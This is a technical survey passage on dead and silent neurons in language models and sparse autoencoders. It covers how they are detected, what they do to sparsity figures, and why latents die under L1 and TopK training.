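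Taking a few tokens from each of many documents largely solves this problem. Bricken and colleagues took activation vectors for 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them together. A run of 102 million of these vectors averages fewer than three per context, so clustering can raise the limit only about threefold.

A larger sample doesn't help if the corpus lacks the text that would activate a unit. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes an audit of a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, many of which never occurred in the training corpus. Some represented tab indentation and Windows line endings, which earlier processing had erased from the code. A neuron for tab indentation in another model would be silent on any sample from this corpus. The team fixed the problem by adding code from sources such as operating-system kernels and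 firmware, where tabs and Windows line endings are common.

To count dead neurons, Voita and colleagues added European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange posts to a collection that already included Wikipedia, Reddit and code. The resulting sample is broad but probably contains little Korean or Arabic. They also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its subject. An analysis that skipped those positions would count these neurons as dead.

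Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their silent neurons may either be unable to fire or respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. They argue that their explanation, in which early layers dedicate neurons to specific patterns, holds either way, and that neurons that fire extremely rarely would even support it. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the difference matters for interpreting the network, because a neuron that can't fire needs no description, while one that responds only to a very rare pattern may be among the most specific in the model.

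### Silence during training

A silent unit can become active during training because its inputs or weights change. Wild and Anderson therefore separate two meanings of "dead" that researchers often combine: the neuron outputs zero on all the data, and it will not turn back on. In the last layer of their model, 12.5% of the neurons were silent on the first training batch, and nearly all of these were active by the end of training.

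They then tested whether neurons that were silent later in training still mattered. At step 50,000 of a million, they took the neurons that were silent in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and forced them to stay at zero for the rest of training. This had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy, but removing the same share of neurons at random made performance collapse.

This is good evidence that the model could do without those neurons, but weaker evidence that they were dead. The 30% amounts to about 59,000 neurons. If each had a density of 0.00001, an average of fewer than one of them would fire per token, compared with nearly 10,000 other neurons. Removing them would hardly affect average accuracy, although it might matter on the few tokens where each one fires.

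*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracks latents that stay silent over windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, to give rare latents time to fire. It also measures a recovery rate, the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. The paper also reports silence within single batches but calls that measure noisy because it often marks rare, meaningful latents as dead.

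A latent can count as recovered even if nothing about it has changed. If it fires at a constant average rate of once per 10 million tokens, it has a 37% chance of being silent in a window of 10 million tokens. If it is silent, it still has a 63% chance of firing in the next window. To distinguish this from a real revival, one could save the weights from the first window and run them on the second window's data. If the old latent fires there too, it was only rare.

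### Proving that a neuron can never fire

A neuron's weights can sometimes prove that it is dead, although no sample can. The proof works because transformers usually normalise the input to a feedforward block, which limits the input's length.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Call the vector $u$ before the gain and bias. Its coordinates have an average square of at most 1, so

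$$\|u\| \le \sqrt{d}.$$

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes this limit geometrically as a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$ that contains every $u$. The limit also holds for RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains that RMSNorm projects each vector onto a sphere of the same radius before applying the gain.

Let the gain be $g$, the normalisation bias $c$, and the neuron's own weights and bias $w_0$ and $b_0$. Its pre-activation is

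$$w_0 \cdot (g \odot u + c) + b_0 = w \cdot u + b, \qquad w = g \odot w_0, \quad b = b_0 + w_0 \cdot c.$$

The dot product $w \cdot u$ can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the pre-activation is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|w\| + b$. The neuron can therefore never fire if

$$b < -\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|.$$

This holds for every possible text, even text unlike the training data, and checking it requires only the weights. Further training could revive the neuron, but only by changing $w$ or $b$, because changes in earlier layers leave the limit on $u$ the same.

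Layer normalisation allows a slightly stronger test. Because the coordinates of $u$ sum to zero, subtracting the mean of $w$ from each of its entries leaves $w \cdot u$ unchanged but can make $w$ shorter. Suppose $d = 4$, $w = (3, 1, 1, -1)$ and $b = -6$. The length of $w$ is 3.46, so the original test requires a bias below −6.93 and is inconclusive. Subtracting the mean gives $(2, 0, 0, -2)$, which has a length of 2.83. The bias now only has to be below −5.66, and it is, so the neuron can't fire.

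The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A neuron that fails the test could fire if $u$ pointed in the right direction, but perhaps no text produces such a vector. If the normalised inputs pointed in random directions, $w \cdot u$ would have a standard deviation of about $\|w\|$. With $d = 4{,}096$, the test would then require a bias 64 standard deviations below zero, although a neuron with a bias only 10 below would practically never fire. Real inputs are not random, so such a neuron isn't necessarily dead, but many dead neurons could fail the test.

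The same argument works for a latent in a ReLU autoencoder if the length of its input has a known limit, which replaces $\sqrt{d}$. But such a limit is the same in every direction. Activations with a large mean lie mostly on one side of zero, and Simon and colleagues found that latents pointing away from that mean can be silent from the start, though some revive during training. The test could easily fail to identify such a latent as dead even though it never fires on real data.

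### Latents that are almost dead

In a histogram of latent densities, Bricken and colleagues found a peak of unreadable latents around 0.0000001, separate from the readable latents around 0.00001. They named the unreadable group the ultralow density cluster. Its latents were neither meaningful nor completely dead, though ideally every latent would be one or the other.

A check for dead units usually misses ultralow-density latents. At a density of 0.0000001, a latent fires about ten times in 102 million vectors, so the procedure that reinitialises silent latents leaves it alone. Bricken and colleagues therefore warn that some latents are "de facto dead" but aren't counted as dead. With longer training, more of the ultralow-density latents died.

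Density alone doesn't always separate these latents from readable ones, and the two groups often overlap in wide dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues could still distinguish them by also considering each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. The encoder vector determines what a latent detects and the decoder vector determines what it adds to the reconstruction, so we would expect the two vectors to be related in a useful latent.

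Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described a replication on another one-layer model in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half of the dictionary formed an ultralow-density cluster, which he defined as latents that fire on less than 0.01% of inputs. That cut-off would include Bricken and colleagues' readable latents, which fire on about 0.001% of inputs, so the two clusters are similar in kind but differ in density.

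Nearly all the latents in Nanda's cluster had the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. On one input, 95% of them fired together. A count of dead latents is therefore less reliable than you would expect from the number of latents, because one unusual input can show that more than half of a dictionary is live.

The shared direction also appeared when Nanda trained with other random seeds, which suggested to him that it reflected something real about the model. He could not work out what the direction meant. When he forced an autoencoder to avoid it, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

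In February 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that ultralow-density latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Readable latents put similar weight on those neurons but also have large weights on others. The team hypothesized that the ultralow-density latents never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, training pushed its activation down, and its weights on all other neurons shrank toward zero.

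The remaining weights point in the same direction because they act as an extra negative bias. The encoder subtracts the decoder's bias from its input before applying the weights. Suppose a neuron is nearly always at 0 and the decoder's bias for it is 0.1. The encoder then nearly always receives −0.1 from that neuron, so a weight of 5 lowers the latent's pre-activation by 0.5. The same neurons can lower the pre-activation of every latent that training pushes toward silence.

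This could also explain Nanda's unusual input. If the quiet neuron in the example rose to 1, the encoder would receive 0.9, and the same weight would raise the pre-activation by 4.5. All the latents that had been inactive because that neuron was quiet could then fire at once.

Anthropic concluded that the cluster was "just a problem" of the L1 penalty killing latents before they learned a useful direction. The team confirmed some implications of this account on larger models but presented the work as informal and preliminary. If the account is right, ultralow-density latents are closer to dead units than to detectors of rare features. A real feature could be equally rare, so very low density isn't enough to identify a latent as one of this group. One also has to check whether its activations have anything in common and whether its encoder direction matches that of many other latents.

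### Silent neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, and they may not even know a silent neuron is there. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, an electrode should pick up about a hundred neurons within 50 micrometres, but researchers usually identify fewer than ten. Many of the missing cells may fire very rarely, but the electrode may also have damaged the tissue, or the probe may block their signals.

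Researchers traditionally moved an electrode through the cortex until they found a neuron that fired vigorously. This favoured fast-firing cells and made the brain look more active than it is. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* describes how this bias led to the suggestion that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent, a "dark matter" problem for neuroscience.

Recording from one cell at a time can show that a silent neuron is alive. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports 190 such recordings from part of the hippocampus in exploring rats, 163 of them from silent neurons. Injecting a small current readily made silent cells fire. An equivalent test on a ReLU neuron would tell us little, because any ReLU neuron fires if its bias is raised far enough. We need to know instead whether any real input makes it fire.

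Whether a neuron in the brain counts as silent also depends on the sample. *Deep layer neurons in the rat medial entorhinal cortex fire sparsely* identifies silent cells using only periods when the rat moved faster than one centimetre per second, so a cell that fired only at rest would count as silent. The researchers added one "virtual spike" to every cell's count so that they could plot firing rates on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show zero. Adding one firing to every latent's count in a sample of $N$ tokens would put dead latents at a density of $1/N$. With 10 million tokens, they would form a peak at 0.0000001, where Bricken and colleagues found the ultralow density cluster.

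## Dead neurons in language models and what they do to sparsity figures

Some language models have layers in which most neurons never activate over millions of tokens, while other models seem to have no dead neurons. In both kinds of model, 97% of neuron activations can be zero on an average token.

### Dead neurons in OPT

In 2023, Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. When the largest model processed over 20 million tokens, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers never fired. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Live neurons fired least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

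Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have many neurons and few concepts to represent. These layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words, and a wide layer can give many of these patterns their own neuron. Later layers deal with meaning and reasoning, where there are far more possible concepts than neurons, so no neurons are left over.

To test for such dedicated neurons, they looked for token detectors, which fire on one to five tokens and almost nothing else. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most detect variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Different layers cover largely different tokens, so the detectors cover over 10,000 tokens across the whole model,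 though no more than about 1,500 in any one layer.

Over 80% of the token detectors also push the model's internal state away from the tokens they detect. For example, one neuron that fires on "school" promotes "district" as the next token and suppresses "school". Voita and colleagues take this as evidence that the model actively removes information about the current word as it predicts the next one.

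The token detectors show that early layers have neurons dedicated to shallow patterns, as the explanation requires. They are weaker evidence about why other neurons are dead. Each layer of the largest model has more than 35,000 neurons, so a layer with 70% dead has about 25,000 dead neurons, over four times the number of token detectors in the entire model. Counting neurons that detect pairs and triples of tokens would narrow this gap, but it wouldn't show that the remaining neurons are dead because the layer had no more patterns to detect.

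### A model with no dead neurons

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) studied T5-Base, an older language model with 3,072 neurons per layer. About half of the neurons fired on each token at the start of training, and an average of 2.7% did by the end.

Li and colleagues checked whether dead neurons accounted for this sparsity by measuring how often each neuron in the first layer fired on 409,600 tokens. None was dead, since even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times in the sample. A few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, while 93.5% fired on less than a tenth. The pattern was similar in the other layers.

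Sample size can't explain why OPT has so many dead neurons and T5 has none. Voita and colleagues tested OPT on about 50 times as many tokens, and more tokens can only reduce the number of neurons that count as dead. Width is a more likely reason, since T5-Base's layers are less than a tenth as wide as those of the largest OPT model. But the models also differ in architecture, training task and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

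In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on entirely random labels, which carried no information about the images. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer fired on an average input. Sparsity also emerged when the images were random. Li and colleagues suspect that training itself is responsible, and show that in a simplified network the first updates tend to push activations down. A network can therefore have sparse activations without having matched its neurons to concepts in the data.

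### Whether silent neurons are spare capacity

If early layers have more neurons than they need, removing the surplus should not hurt performance. Wild and Anderson's masking experiment seems to confirm this, since their model's performance held up without its silent neurons but collapsed when a random 30% of neurons were masked.

However, the random mask is a weak control. About 70% of the neurons it removed were in use, so the collapse mainly shows that the network needs its working neurons. Removing the live neurons that fired least often would have been a stricter test of whether inactivity identifies the neurons a network can do without.

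Wild and Anderson then trained a model with 32,768 neurons in each of its six layers, counted the neurons in each layer that fired in a batch at the end of training, and trained a second model from scratch with those counts as its layer widths.

| Layer | Used in first model | Share of 32,768 | Used in second model | Share of those available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,455 | 22.7% | 1,364 | 18.2% |
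| 2 | 24,807 | 75.7% | 18,529 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 22,743 | 69.4% | 16,079 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 24,478 | 74.7% | 19,455 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 27,926 | 85.2% | 24,171 | 86.5% |
| 6 | 32,200 | 98.2% | 31,730 | 98.5% |

The second model used 1,364 neurons in its first layer, but it should have used nearly all of the roughly 7,455 if the first layer needed that many and the rest were surplus. Each layer again left a similar share of its neurons unused, and the second model performed substantially worse.

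This is hard to reconcile with a simple surplus of neurons. Wild and Anderson propose instead that only a certain fraction of a layer's random starting weights is suitable for the features the layer tends to learn, so a narrower layer has proportionally fewer suitable neurons. Their comparison of models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer fits this explanation less well. The wider models used a smaller share of their neurons, as one would expect if a layer needed some minimum number.

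The masking and retraining results are compatible because they concern different stages of training. A wide layer may provide more starting points early in training, even if the network can drop most of them later. The experiment doesn't establish this, because five of the six layers were noticeably narrower in the second model. The loss in performance may have come from the middle layers, where most neurons were in use, rather than from the first layer.

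Wild and Anderson also doubt the usual account of neuron death, in which an unlucky update pushes a neuron so far below zero that it stops firing. In their main model, 97% of the first layer's neurons fired in the first training batch and only 13% in the last. But very few turned off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate peaked and accidental deaths seem most likely.

Their own comparison of learning rates partly supports the accidental account. The final model used 77% of its neurons in a batch with a peak learning rate of 0.001, 72% at 0.002, and about 70% at both 0.003 and 0.005. In the first layer, use fell from 37% at 0.001 to 13% at 0.003, then rose to 20% at 0.005. Larger updates therefore went with more unused neurons, but only up to a learning rate of 0.003. The model trained at 0.003 performed best despite using the fewest neurons, so a large number of unused neurons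 doesn't necessarily mean that training went badly.

### Language models trained with an L1 penalty

These models became sparse without a penalty on their activations. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia later trained language models with an L1 penalty, mainly to make them faster. They used gated feedforward blocks with ReLU on the gate, so a neuron is exactly zero whenever its gate is.

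Their model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 neurons per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 were active per token. The coefficient they recommend, 0.00002, reduced that to 29, so 99.5% of activations were zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell only slightly, from 46.4% to 46.2%.

At this setting, over 30% of the neurons were dead on average across layers, and stronger penalties produced more dead neurons. Cetin and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it never activates during a training step of just over a million tokens. By the $3/N$ rule, such a neuron could still have a density of up to about one in 350,000. Most deaths occurred within roughly the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps.

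They tried two ways of preventing them. One was to train without the penalty for 5,000 steps and then raise it gradually over another 5,000. The other was to partly reset a dead neuron's gate weights after every training step,

$$w \leftarrow 0.9\,w + 0.1\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise on the scale of the original starting weights. Repeating this step shrinks the weights that keep the gate closed until random variation can open it.

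| Training | Penalty coefficient | Dead neurons | Active per token | Task accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00002 | over 30% | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
| Resetting dead neurons | 0.00002 | almost none | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| Gradual penalty | 0.0003 | almost none | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

The first two rows are almost a controlled test of whether a sparsity figure can reveal dead neurons. Both models have 29 active neurons per token and 99.5% zeros, but about a third of the neurons are dead in one and almost none in the other. Reviving the neurons spread the same amount of activity over more neurons without making the code denser.

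Revival also made little difference to performance. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, which Cetin and colleagues call a small boost, but elsewhere they treat differences of about that size as random. The loss barely changed. They regard these results as preliminary and suggest that revival might help more at higher sparsity. The gradual penalty also avoided dead neurons, but it left almost four times as many neurons active per token, even though its final coefficient was 15 times as large.

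### How many of the live neurons fire at once

To separate dead neurons from sparse firing, one can divide by the number of live neurons instead of the total. Suppose that a layer has $n$ neurons, that $k$ of them are active on an average token, and that a fraction $\delta$ are dead. Then

$$\text{share of zeros} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{average density of live neurons} = \frac{k}{(1-\delta)\,n}.$$

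Leaving out the dead neurons multiplies the average density by $1/(1-\delta)$. For the L1-trained model with 30% dead, it rises from 0.51% to 0.74%, so more than 99% of the live neurons are still silent on an average token. Dead neurons hardly affect the sparsity figure in this case. With 87% dead, as in the first layer of Wild and Anderson's main model, leaving them out makes the density more than seven times higher.

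| Layer | Zeros on an average token | Neurons that fire in 512 tokens | Neurons that fire in 8,192 tokens | Share of these active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The first layer activates 31% of its used neurons on an average token, ten times the share in the last layer, even though the two layers have similar proportions of zeros (95.9% and 97.0%). Averaging over layers would conceal this difference. The whole model has 95% zeros and uses about 70% of its neurons in a batch, so its average density among used neurons is 7%, far from the density of either layer.

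The 31% figure also has a weakness, because its denominator, the number of live neurons, depends on the sample. If every silent neuron in the first layer turned out to fire once in a million tokens, all of them would count as live and the average density would drop to 4.1%, although the layer would behave almost as before. This seems unlikely on similar text, since increasing the sample from 512 to 8,192 tokens raised the share of neurons in use only from 12.2% to 13.3%.

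Wild and Anderson also measured how often individual neurons fire, counting only those that fire at least once in a given sequence. Among these, the median neuron fires on 13.5% of the sequence's tokens in the first layer and 0.6% in the last. The most active tenth fire on at least 94.6% of tokens in the first layer and at least 6.9% in the last.

These figures show that little of the first layer's activity is specific to a token. A sequence uses about 4,000 of the layer's neurons, and roughly 1,340 are active on an average token. About 400 neurons fire on nearly every token, so they make up more than a quarter of the active neurons each time. Knowing that one of them is active gives almost no information about which token the model is processing, although the strength of its activation may still be informative.

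Wild and Anderson describe two extreme ways in which a layer could represent tokens. In one, every neuron is active on every token and the information lies in the exact values. In the other, neurons are either on or off and the information lies in which ones are on. They think the first layer is closer to representing tokens by exact values, and the last two layers are closer to representing them by which neurons are on. A list of active neurons would then describe a token better in the last two layers than in the first, even though all three have similar percentages of zeros.

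### Neurons that join in as the text goes on

*ReLU Strikes Back* uses the term aggregated sparsity for the share of neurons that have not yet fired on any token, which can never rise as a model reads more text. In an OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, 97% of the activations were zero on a single token, and about half of the neurons were still unused after 150 tokens. If each neuron had an independent 3% chance of firing on every token, only about 1% would remain unused after 150 tokens, since $0.97^{150} \approx 0.01$.

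The real figure is so much higher because neighbouring tokens reuse many of the same neurons and because some neurons may be dead. Continuing the curve across many unrelated texts separates these two causes, since neurons that respond to other topics will start to fire and dead neurons will not. In Wild and Anderson's fifth layer, most of the neurons that were silent in one sequence fired in at least one of the other fifteen, but in the first layer hardly any did.

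### Population sparsity, lifetime sparsity and even use

*Sparse Filtering*, a 2011 paper by Ngiam, Koh and colleagues on learning features from images and sound, lists three desirable properties of a code. They are easier to picture using a table with a row for each unit and a column for each input.

- Population sparsity: each column has few nonzero entries, so only a few units are active on any one input.
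- Lifetime sparsity: each row has few nonzero entries, so each unit is active on only a few inputs.
- High dispersal, or even use: every row has about the same mean squared activation, so no unit is much more active overall than another.

Ngiam and colleagues note that high dispersal means fewer inactive units in codes with more units than input dimensions. They don't consider it strictly necessary for a good code, but found that enforcing it prevents solutions in which the same units are always active. Their method divides each unit's activations by the square root of their summed squares over all inputs, so that every unit has the same sum of squares. It then scales each input's activations to a common length and minimises the sum of their absolute values, which favours a few large activations per input over many moderate ones.

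They argue that the first and third properties together produce the second. If most entries in each column are zero, and activity is spread evenly over the rows, then each row must also contain many zeros. Dead units break this argument because they alone can account for most of the zeros. Wild and Anderson's first layer has high population sparsity, yet many of its live neurons fire on a large share of tokens.

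The argument is also inexact, because equal mean squares don't imply equal densities. A unit that fires on 10% of inputs at strength 1 has a mean square of 0.1, and so does a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs at strength 10. Perfectly equal densities would also be a poor goal. Arabic script is much rarer than commas in English text, so a code with a readable unit for each would use the two units very unevenly. Uneven use is therefore not a defect in itself, although a unit that never fires on any text contributes nothing.

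Some researchers think that adding dead units should increase measured sparsity. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compare 15 measures using six criteria, several borrowed from economists who study inequality. They treat activity as wealth, so a code is sparse when a few units hold most of it. By their "Babies" criterion, adding individuals with no wealth, which correspond to dead units, should make the distribution sparser.

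They also prove that some otherwise reasonable requirements make this unavoidable. Suppose a measure rises when activity moves from a less active unit to a more active one, and stays the same when all activity is multiplied by a constant or the whole set of units is duplicated. If we take several copies of a code and distribute all of one copy's activity among the matching units in the others, every transfer goes from a less active unit to a more active one, so sparsity rises. Apart from scale and duplication, the result is the original code with a dead unit added. Any measure with these three properties therefore rises when dead units are added, so one has to remove them before applying it.

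The Babies criterion makes sense for signals, where a zero is a real measurement, but is less suitable for comparing networks, because designers can add any number of units that never fire. Neither L0 nor the percentage of zeros is sufficient alone, since dead units raise the percentage without affecting L0, and duplicating every unit doubles L0 but leaves the percentage unchanged.

### A layer with 7,000 dead neurons

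Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 7,000 are dead, and 300 of the others are active on each token. The table compares this layer with one that has no dead neurons, and with the original layer after its dead neurons are deleted.

| | No dead neurons | 7,000 dead | Dead neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Active on each token | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Zeros | 97% | 97% | 90% |
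| Average density of live neurons | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Bits to name the active set | about 1,940 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |

Deleting the dead neurons doesn't change the layer's output on any token in the data, but it lowers the share of zeros from 97% to 90%. Keeping them improves population sparsity and doesn't change the lifetime sparsity of the other 3,000 neurons. It also makes use across neurons less even, because 70% of the rows have a mean square of zero.

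The last row of the table uses the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible active sets, which is $\log_2\binom{10000}{300}$ for the first layer and $\log_2\binom{3000}{300}$ for the other two. The layer with dead neurons can produce far fewer sets than the layer without them, even though both have 300 active neurons and 97% zeros. Both values are upper limits on the information, because they assume that every set of 300 live neurons is equally likely. In a real layer, neurons that fire together, or that fire almost all the time, would reduce the information further.

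Someone reading the code needs only 3,000 descriptions for the layer with dead neurons, but each description has to cover 10% of tokens on average instead of 3%. Suppose the live neurons in both layers respond to features that each occur on 1% of tokens and never together. The average live neuron would then respond to ten features in the layer with dead neurons and three in the other layer.

### What a paper should report

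A paper on a sparse code should give the number of units and the average L0 for each layer, not just a percentage of zeros for the whole model. It should also indicate how much L0 varies between tokens. At the strongest penalty that Cetin and colleagues tried, less than one neuron per layer was active on average, but a small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred.

The paper should also report how many units are dead, the cut-off for counting a unit as dead, and the number and variety of texts in the sample. A curve of how many units have fired after 1,000 tokens, a million tokens and so on is better than a single count, because it shows whether silent units are still starting to fire. For live units, a histogram of densities is more informative than an average. If there is no room for a histogram, the median and 90th percentile would be enough to distinguish Wild and Anderson's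 first layer from their last.

A single measure of how evenly a code uses its units can be useful too. Neuroscientists often use the Treves-Rolls measure, which Ngiam and colleagues relate to their own objective. Applied to the densities $f_1, \dots, f_n$, it is

$$s = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

The measure $s$ equals 1 if all units fire equally often. In the layer with 7,000 dead neurons, if the other 3,000 each fire on 10% of tokens, $s$ is $0.03^2/0.003 = 0.3$, the share of neurons in use. If the dead neurons turned out to fire once in a million tokens, the number of dead units would fall from 7,000 to zero and the average density of live units from 10% to 3%, but $s$ would still be 0.3. It therefore depends much less on sample size than a count of dead units does. However, $s$ can't distinguish a layer full of dead units from one with many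 rarely active but readable units, so it can't replace the count or the histogram.

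## Why latents die in sparse autoencoders

Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of the same size and sparsity on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and the share of latents that were dead ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Even within the protein model ESM3, it was over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones. Latents die when the pressure for sparsity is too strong, when all activations share a large constant offset, or when activations vary in only a few directions. In each case they tend to stay dead, because latents learn only when they fire.

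### Why a silent latent can't move

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Take a latent with encoder vector $w_i$, decoder vector $d_i$ and activation $z_i$, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one input. If the latent fires, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(e \cdot d_i)\,(x - b), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e.$$

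If a latent doesn't fire on an input, the gradients of the reconstruction error with respect to its encoder weights $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ are both zero. A slight change to $w_i$ leaves the latent inactive, and a change to $d_i$ has no effect because the activation $z_i$ is zero. The gradients are zero however large the error is, even if $d_i$ is exactly the direction the reconstruction lacks.

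TopK blocks the gradient in more cases than ReLU alone, because even a latent with a positive pre-activation gets no gradient unless it is among the $k$ largest. Simon and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to die. A latent is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input, and dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest.

A dead latent can revive only if something else changes. In a language model, a dead neuron can revive because earlier layers keep changing its inputs during training. An autoencoder trains on the activations of a finished model, so its inputs stay the same. However, the bias $b$, which the encoder subtracts from every input, can still change, and under TopK a dead latent moves up the ranking when the active ones weaken.

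The optimiser can also kill a latent that has just revived. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages shrink while a latent is inactive, and the second adjusts much more slowly when gradients return, so the first updates are too large. With the usual settings (0.9 and 0.999), a single gradient after a long inactive period moves a weight by about three times the learning rate immediately, and by about thirty times in total as the first average decays. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which such updates made the latent inactive again. They report that SparseAdam, a variant that updates the averages only when the gradient is nonzero, substantially reduces this kind of death.

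### Pressure for sparsity

A strong L1 penalty can silence a latent before it has learned a useful direction, as Anthropic argued about ultralow-density latents. Simon and colleagues show this with a ReLU autoencoder on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They set up the autoencoder so that the offset killed no latents at the start, but with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, about 80% of the latents died during training.

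Raising the L1 penalty gradually seems to help. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had no problem with dead latents in L1 autoencoders as long as the penalty rose linearly over the first third of training. These autoencoders had an average L0 of 15 to 45, so the result may not hold for sparser codes.

Under TopK, a smaller $k$ means more competition among latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) gives figures on dead latents from medical search. Its autoencoders take text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole query or document, and training also pulls the codes of queries toward those of relevant documents. The paper counts a latent as dead if it fired on none of about 246,000 training texts. By the $3/N$ rule, such a latent could still fire on up to about one in 82,000 texts. The table lists the paper's settings by the share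 of latents that can fire on one text.

| Embedding model | Latents ($n$) | $k$ | $k/n$ | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 1.0% |

For Gemini, cutting $k$ from 256 to 64 increased the dead share sevenfold. The BGE dictionary seems to have a much smaller dead share at the same $k$, but it also has only a third as many latents. Across both models, the dead share falls as $k/n$ rises, which suggests that the number of latents per active slot matters more than $k$ itself. Six settings with three runs each are too few to establish this, and the dead shares at the two highest values of $k/n$ are too close to tell apart.

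Some of these latents may still fire, but only rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, of which about 34 were present at a time. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents and found that dead latents became more common in BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders at the lowest L0 they tried, 15. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. The latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to register in the window used to detect death. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the autoencoders had settled into poor solutions.

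A third type, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, had no dead latents in any of their settings. It selects latents one at a time, each time choosing the direction that best matches what the earlier ones have left unexplained. It had the best reconstruction of all the types they tested but was poor at recovering the true features, so a dictionary with no dead latents can still have learned the wrong features.

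A learning rate that is too high can also kill latents by making updates overshoot, but Simon and colleagues' evidence for this is unclear. They write that the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90% on artificial data, however the activations were prepared, but also that autoencoders with the offset removed stayed below 6% at every learning rate they tried.

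### A constant offset in the activations

Simon and colleagues noticed that in the layers where most latents died, a few coordinates of the activation vector were large and nearly constant across inputs. Before training begins, these coordinates can already determine which latents fire.

Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. At the start of training the biases are usually zero, so a latent's pre-activation is $w \cdot x$, which splits into two parts:

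$$w \cdot x = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}.$$

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets about 10 from it on every input, and one with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. If the encoder vector has length 1, the other coordinates together add a contribution with a standard deviation of only about 1. The first latent's pre-activation is therefore positive on practically every input, and the second latent never fires. Only latents with almost no weight on the large coordinate switch on and off depending on the input.

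To measure how severe the offset is, Simon and colleagues compare the length of $\mu$ with the length of $\sigma$, the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

The share of latents that are dead at the start follows from $\gamma$. The encoder vectors start as random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, so the dot product of each with any fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$. The constant part therefore varies from latent to latent with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part changes from input to input with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

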